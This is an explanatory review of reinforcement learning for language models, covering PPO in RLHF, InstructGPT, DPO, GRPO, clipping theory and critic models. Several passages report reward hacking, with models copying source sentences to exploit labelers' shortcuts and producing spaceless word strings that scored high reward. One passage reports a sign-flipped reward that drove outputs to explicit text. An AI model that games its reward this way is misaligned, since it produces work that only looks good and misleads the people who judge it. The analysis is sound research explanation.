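Labelers preferred the models trained on 5,000 human comparisons to the original model 86% of the time for descriptiveness and 88% for positive style. In each comparison, a labeler chose the best of four continuations. Using 20,000 comparisons gave no clear improvement. Labelers also preferred the positive-style model 77% of the time to one trained on scores from an automatic classifier of product reviews. The team trained both models by reinforcement learning, so the 77% result shows the value of human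 feedback as a source of reward but does not test the choice of PPO.

Another of their experiments tested PPO itself. For any score and any $\beta$, the best possible policy is known:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\text{score}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

When $\beta$ is 0.1, a one-point lead in score multiplies a response's relative probability by about 22,000, so even a small error in the reward model can have a large effect. Sampling from this policy directly is impractical when it is far from the starting model, but the team could estimate its reward at modest distances. They did this with a smaller model, using the review classifier as the reward. After 2 million continuations, PPO was still well short of the best possible reward, although longer training closed most of the gap.

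Summarization worked less well. The team trained models on 60,000 comparisons and called the results "smart copiers". The models copied 98% of their sentences whole from the source for news articles and 71% for Reddit posts. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit, but they preferred the first three sentences of the text to the models' summaries. Copying did keep the summaries accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from a model trained on human-written examples. They suspected that labelers were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, and that PPO had then optimized the model for that shortcut.

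In a more extreme case, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while reorganizing the code. This would normally lead to gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model still wrote natural language while being trained to get the lowest ratings. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

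### InstructGPT

OpenAI next applied the method to the requests of its customers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 and trained it in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings.
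3. PPO trained the model to score well on the reward model, using about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

During PPO training, the model wrote 256,000 responses in batches of 512, and PPO went through each batch once, in eight gradient steps. The clipping range was the usual 0.8 to 1.2, and $\beta$ was 0.02. In the 2017 robot experiments, PPO had taken 320 steps per batch. With only eight, the policy had less chance to move away from the policy that wrote the batch, so clipping probably mattered less here.

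Labelers preferred responses from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to respond. On tasks such as summarization, where the response should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final training of the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than a tenth of what OpenAI Five had used and under 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

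PPO also made the model worse at some standard language tests. To counter this, Ouyang and colleagues mixed in updates that raised the probability of ordinary text from GPT-3's training data, a variant they called PPO-ptx. Unless they specify otherwise, "InstructGPT" refers to this variant. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt contains no worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
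|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

PPO-ptx more than reversed the loss on HellaSwag and recovered most of it on SQuADv2, but it hardly helped on DROP. The supervised-only model already scored far below GPT-3 on DROP, so PPO cannot be the only cause of the low score there. In tests on the smallest model, raising the KL penalty instead, even to 100 times its usual weight, did not restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward.

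Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised-only model 73.4% of the time, which is the closest thing to a measurement of what PPO added. However, the two models differ in more than the PPO stage. The supervised-only model was trained on the contractors' examples for 16 passes, while PPO started from a model trained on them for two, with some ordinary text mixed in. Only InstructGPT's training used the rankings from step 2. The 73.4% therefore measures the value of the reward model and PPO together, and another algorithm might have worked equally well with the same reward model.

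Some of InstructGPT's faults probably came from the feedback. The largest model was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, and it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. During training, labelers also put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. When a prompt asked for biased and offensive text, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

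### Reproducing RLHF outside OpenAI

Other researchers had trouble reproducing OpenAI's RLHF results. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) therefore took on the easier task of reproducing OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts. They built the whole process from scratch on Pythia, a family of open language models, and trained three sizes with four random seeds each. Their models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

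As with games and robots, the results depended on small details, and the paper lists more than 20. For example, Huang and colleagues turned off dropout. Dropout switches off parts of the network at random, so a token's probability changes from one calculation to the next, and the probability ratio differs from 1 before any update. Schulman and colleagues had criticized TRPO for being incompatible with dropout, but in this setting PPO did not work properly with it either. The team also gave a fixed reward of −1 to any summary without an end marker, because the reward model had learned to score summaries only at that marker.

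Two runs of the smallest model, which had 1 billion parameters, drifted unusually far from the starting model and earned higher rewards than the other runs, even after the KL penalty. Yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some of the summaries consisted of long strings of words with no spaces. PPO had raised the reward, but the reward was a poor measure of quality. The smallest reward models agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance.

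PPO trained both a champion Dota 2 team and a language model that followed instructions far better than GPT-3. These results don't show that PPO was necessary, since Christiano and colleagues had managed with A2C and TRPO, and neither Ziegler's team nor Ouyang's tried another training algorithm on the same reward. The copied summaries and the strings without spaces also show that a high reward doesn't mean people got what they wanted.

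## PPO compared with its alternatives for language models

Whether PPO is still the standard way to train language models depends on how PPO is defined. The 2017 version has both a clipped objective and a critic. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call PPO the dominant algorithm for language models, but they use the name for any method with the clipped objective. That includes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic, so their claim could be false for the 2017 version. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), an alternative from 2023, has neither clipping nor a critic.

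### DPO's case against PPO

RLHF with PPO usually involves four models: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model and the critic. The policy also has to write new responses throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the human comparisons directly. They began with the formula for the best possible policy, which Ziegler's team had used to test PPO, and rearranged it to give the score:

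$$\text{score}(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference in scores that predicts people's preferences. The policy itself can therefore predict which of two responses people will prefer:

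$$P_\theta(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(g(y_1) - g(y_2))}}, \qquad g(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}.$$

DPO adjusts the model's weights so that its predictions of which response people prefer match their choices. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of one response by 5 and lowered that of the other by 5, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 73%. DPO is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of comparisons.

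Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on summarizing Reddit posts with a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57%. When people compared the two directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. In a smaller test on writing positive movie reviews, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

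The comparison on dialogue was less direct. Rafailov and colleagues could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the base model, so they had a reward model pick the best of 128 responses and used that as a rough stand-in for PPO. The PPO baseline on summaries may also have been too weak. PPO's win rate was nearly 80% in the later reproduction by Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, although they used a slightly larger model and a different judge.

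Two replies in 2024 examined how the methods differ. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* gives a counterexample with three responses. Suppose people prefer the first response to the second, nobody has rated the third, and the starting model never writes the third. DPO's objective depends only on the first two responses and is optimized whenever the policy never writes the second. A policy that writes the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time is therefore optimal for DPO. PPO cannot produce this policy because the KL penalty for writing the third response is infinite.

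A real language model gives every response at least a tiny probability, so the penalty would be large but not infinite. The problem remains, though, because human comparisons cover only a very small share of possible responses. During PPO training, the reward model scores what the language model currently writes, so PPO can correct a drift towards strange responses if those scores are correct. The reward model that favoured summaries without spaces did not score them correctly.

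*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) draws the same distinction between fresh and fixed data, and says DPO needs less computation and engineering. The study compared the two methods on many datasets and also varied PPO's reward model and training prompts, neither of which DPO uses. Because PPO's performance can vary with these choices, a PPO model that loses to DPO may have had a poor reward model.

### GRPO and the cost of dropping the critic

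On math and coding tasks, a program can often check whether an answer is correct, which removes the need for a reward model. The critic is then an obvious place to save memory. As Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, it is typically about as large as the policy. Qi and colleagues add that its estimates are often noisy.

GRPO writes a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer $i$ is

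$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

where $G$ is the number of answers, and every token in the answer gets the same advantage. If two of four answers are correct, the correct ones get +1 and the others −1. If only one of 16 is correct, it gets +3.9 and each of the others −0.26. If all the answers are correct, or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from.

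This saves memory, but it needs more answers per prompt and assigns credit and blame to individual steps less precisely. If an answer makes a sound argument and then an arithmetic slip in the last line, GRPO lowers the probability of the sound steps along with the slip. Such errors can average out over many answers, but a good critic could have distinguished the sound steps from the slip. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to prompts on which success or failure is rare. A later version, Dr. GRPO, omits the division, so the single correct answer out of 16 gets +0.94.

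GRPO kept the clipped objective, so any fault in clipping affects it as well as PPO.

### What theory says about clipping

PPO's clipping does not keep every probability ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, so it does not guarantee that the KL divergence stays small. If the ratios did stay in that range, the divergence could not exceed roughly $\epsilon^2/2$, or 0.02 when $\epsilon = 0.2$, according to Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *EPIC*.

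Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, set aside the connection to TRPO and treated PPO as a policy gradient method that reuses its data. The first gradient step in a round points in the right direction on average, apart from errors in the advantages. Later steps are less reliable because the policy has moved away from the one that collected the data. They proved that this extra error grows at most in proportion to how far the weights have moved. From this they derived a bound on the gradient of the expected reward $J$, which in simplified form is

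$$\min\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta n M} + c_1 (\eta n)^2 + \frac{c_2\,\eta n}{\epsilon} + \frac{c_3}{N} + c_4 b^2.$$

The minimum is over the starting points of all passes through the data. $M$ is the number of rounds, $n$ the number of gradient steps per round, $\eta$ the learning rate, $N$ the batch size, $\Delta_0$ the initial shortfall from the best possible reward, and $b$ the largest systematic error in the advantages. Longer training shrinks the first term, and a smaller learning rate shrinks the next two. The last two remain no matter how long training lasts, so a poor critic weakens the theorem's guarantee. A gradient near zero means only that no small change to the policy would help much, so a far better policy may still exist.

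The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards, probabilities that change smoothly with the weights, and advantage estimates with limited error. It also uses a simpler form of clipping, which ignores any sample outside the range, whether its advantage is positive or negative. Döring and colleagues call the constants "huge", so the bound is no guide to practical settings. The clipping range appears only in the third term, which grows as the range narrows, so the theorem helps explain why reusing data can work but not why clipping would help.

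Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, found that clipping limits how much data each round of PPO needs. They studied a version with a KL penalty that measures change from the latest policy, so the reference point moves after every round. In their analysis, the penalty determines how far each round should go, while clipping stops a few samples with very large ratios from dominating the estimate. The 2017 paper had instead presented clipping and a KL penalty as alternatives.

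The theory also links their settings. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a penalty weight of $\beta$ corresponds to a clipping range from $e^{-2/\beta}$ to $e^{2/\beta}$. A weight of 10 gives a range of 0.82 to 1.22, and a weight of 1 gives 0.14 to 7.4. These ratios are for whole responses, which the theory treats as single actions, so researchers cannot simply use them as limits for individual tokens.

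Huang, Jiang and colleagues also found a problem that a KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent. In an example they constructed, the starting model needs at most six tries on average to write the best response. Training with the plain policy gradient, on which PPO and GRPO build, at first raises the average reward but makes that response extremely rare, so progress then stalls for a very long time. Moving the reference point avoids this in their models, though their full guarantees cover only policies much simpler than a language model.

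### Rare and common tokens

An Atari game has at most 18 actions, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, most of them very unlikely at any given point. Qi and colleagues argue that this makes the probability ratio a poor measure of how much the model has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO does not clip it. Yet the second change moves 0.19 of the total probability, about 19 times as much as the first.

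Divergence PPO limits the change in a token's probability instead of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. In its simplest form, it ignores a sample if the token's probability has already moved by more than a set amount and the update would push it further. A rare token can become many times more likely in one round of training, while a common token's probability can fall less than it could under PPO.

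The evidence is stronger for rare tokens than for common ones. When Qi and colleagues turned off clipping for tokens with a probability below 0.1, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned faster. To study instability, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 math problems it could already solve, so a sound method should get nearly all of them right. Methods with no limit on updates collapsed. Blocking only the updates that cut a token's probability by 0.5 or more in answers with a negative advantage was enough to prevent this, although these made up at most 0.5% of all updates. But a fall that large always lowers the ratio to 0.5 or less, so ordinary clipping at 0.8 would block the same updates. The experiment therefore shows that some limit is needed, but not that it has to be a limit on probability.

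The limit's effect also depends on which probabilities it measures change from. Training systems often use one program to write answers and another to compute gradients. The two give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights, so the ratio can differ from 1 before any update, as it can with dropout. Divergence PPO was stable when it measured change from the probabilities recorded as the answers were written, but collapsed when it used recalculated ones.

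In larger tests with five model configurations, Divergence PPO learned faster than GRPO and scored higher on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. It also earned more reward in two RLHF experiments, although higher reward-model scores are weak evidence of better responses. The main comparisons were with methods that have no critic, so they are evidence about PPO only in the broad sense.

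Other researchers also consider clipping a weak point but disagree about what is wrong with it. Çağatan and colleagues object that the gradient vanishes outside the range, so a token's own term cannot pull its ratio back once it has gone too far. They kept the ratio but replaced clipping with a smooth penalty:

$$r_i\hat A_i - \frac{|\hat A_i|}{2\epsilon}(r_i - 1)^2.$$

For a positive advantage, this is highest at a ratio of $1+\epsilon$, the edge of PPO's range. Beyond that point, the gradient pushes the ratio back. In their math experiments, GRPO became unstable at around eight passes over each batch and in most cases collapsed by 16. The new version stayed stable for longer and reached similar accuracy. Its main benefit there was that it tolerated heavy data reuse, which matters less in a setup like InstructGPT's, with one pass per batch. In an RLHF experiment, the new version also reduced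 the drop in performance on general benchmarks from 12–16% to 4–5%. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined the two ideas by applying a smooth penalty to the change in probability.

Li and colleagues object to judging each token separately, because small changes multiply. If every token in a 1,000-token response becomes 1% more likely, each ratio is well within the range, but the whole response becomes about 21,000 times as likely. Their method, EPIC, uses the combined ratio of all tokens up to the current one. In tests with outdated training data, it scored 6.5 percentage points higher than Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO that uses one ratio for the entire response.

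### The return of the critic

Critic models work poorly on long answers. On a math problem the only reward comes at the end, and generalized advantage estimation gives it less weight at tokens further from the end. With $\lambda = 0.99$ and no discounting, the reward's weight at the start of a 1,000-token answer is only about 0.00004, so the advantage there consists almost entirely of the critic's predictions, including their errors.

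*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) describes two attempts from 2025 to fix this. VC-PPO trains the critic before the policy starts to learn and uses separate values of $\lambda$ for the two. VAPO adds a $\lambda$ that depends on the length of the answer. Qi, Zhou and Lee adopted a version with $\lambda = 1 - 1/(0.4L)$ for an answer of $L$ tokens, which keeps the weight of the final result at about 8% at the start of an answer of any length.

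Qi, Zhou and Lee then returned to the 1,460 solvable problems and changed standard PPO one part at a time. With $\lambda = 1$, PPO's reward rose at first and then collapsed. Replacing clipping with Divergence PPO, without changing the critic, made training stable, so clipping caused the collapse in this test. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99, which makes training rely more on the critic, made it unstable again. The critic was predicting values outside the range from 0 to 1, although every reward was either 0 or 1. Restricting its predictions to that range stopped the instability.

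They also trained the critic on final results alone and stopped rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, a common step in PPO code. As a policy approaches perfection, its advantages should shrink towards zero, but rescaling turns the remaining noise into large updates.

The finished recipe generates one answer per prompt. In larger tests, Qi, Zhou and Lee compared it with Dr. GRPO, which generated 16 answers per prompt but used fewer prompts, so the total number of answers was the same. On about 40,000 math problems, the recipe did better with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and with one of two 30-billion-parameter models, and about as well with the other. On open-ended prompts, where another model graded the answers, the recipe learned faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up. Researchers can also show the critic the correct answer during training, because only the policy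 is needed afterwards. This improved results on the large set of math problems.

These results are good evidence that a critic can work, but not that PPO works in its original form, because every method in the larger tests, including Dr. GRPO, used Divergence PPO instead of clipping. The tests also matched the number of answers but not the computation or memory, and the critic's extra use of both was a main reason for dropping it. All three authors had also worked on the paper that proposed Divergence PPO, so the finding that PPO collapses without it needs confirmation from another group.

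### What developers use

The direct comparisons do not establish a ranking. DPO's early wins came on summaries and movie reviews, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and human or simulated preferences. Most tests of GRPO and its successors used math problems with automatic checking. Tuning also varied. Rafailov and colleagues hardly tuned DPO, while Qi, Zhou and Lee adjusted their recipe step by step on a small test problem. Two methods that generate the same number of answers may also use different amounts of compute if one has to train a critic.

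Developers have not settled on one method. In October 2026, Li and colleagues listed DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 as using GRPO, and Ling-2.6, Qwen-AgentWorld and Harvey Tenet as using GSPO. According to Huang, Jiang and colleagues, Kimi K1.5 and K2 were trained without clipping or a critic, using a squared-error loss that fits the log of the probability ratio to how far each response's reward exceeds a baseline, such as the average reward for that prompt.

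According to these accounts, none of the six developers' models used PPO in the narrow sense. The models trained with GRPO used PPO in the broad sense, and so did those trained with GSPO, if clipping the ratio for a whole response counts as PPO. Neither account covers the main models of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the evidence does not show which method was used to train the most capable systems of 2026.
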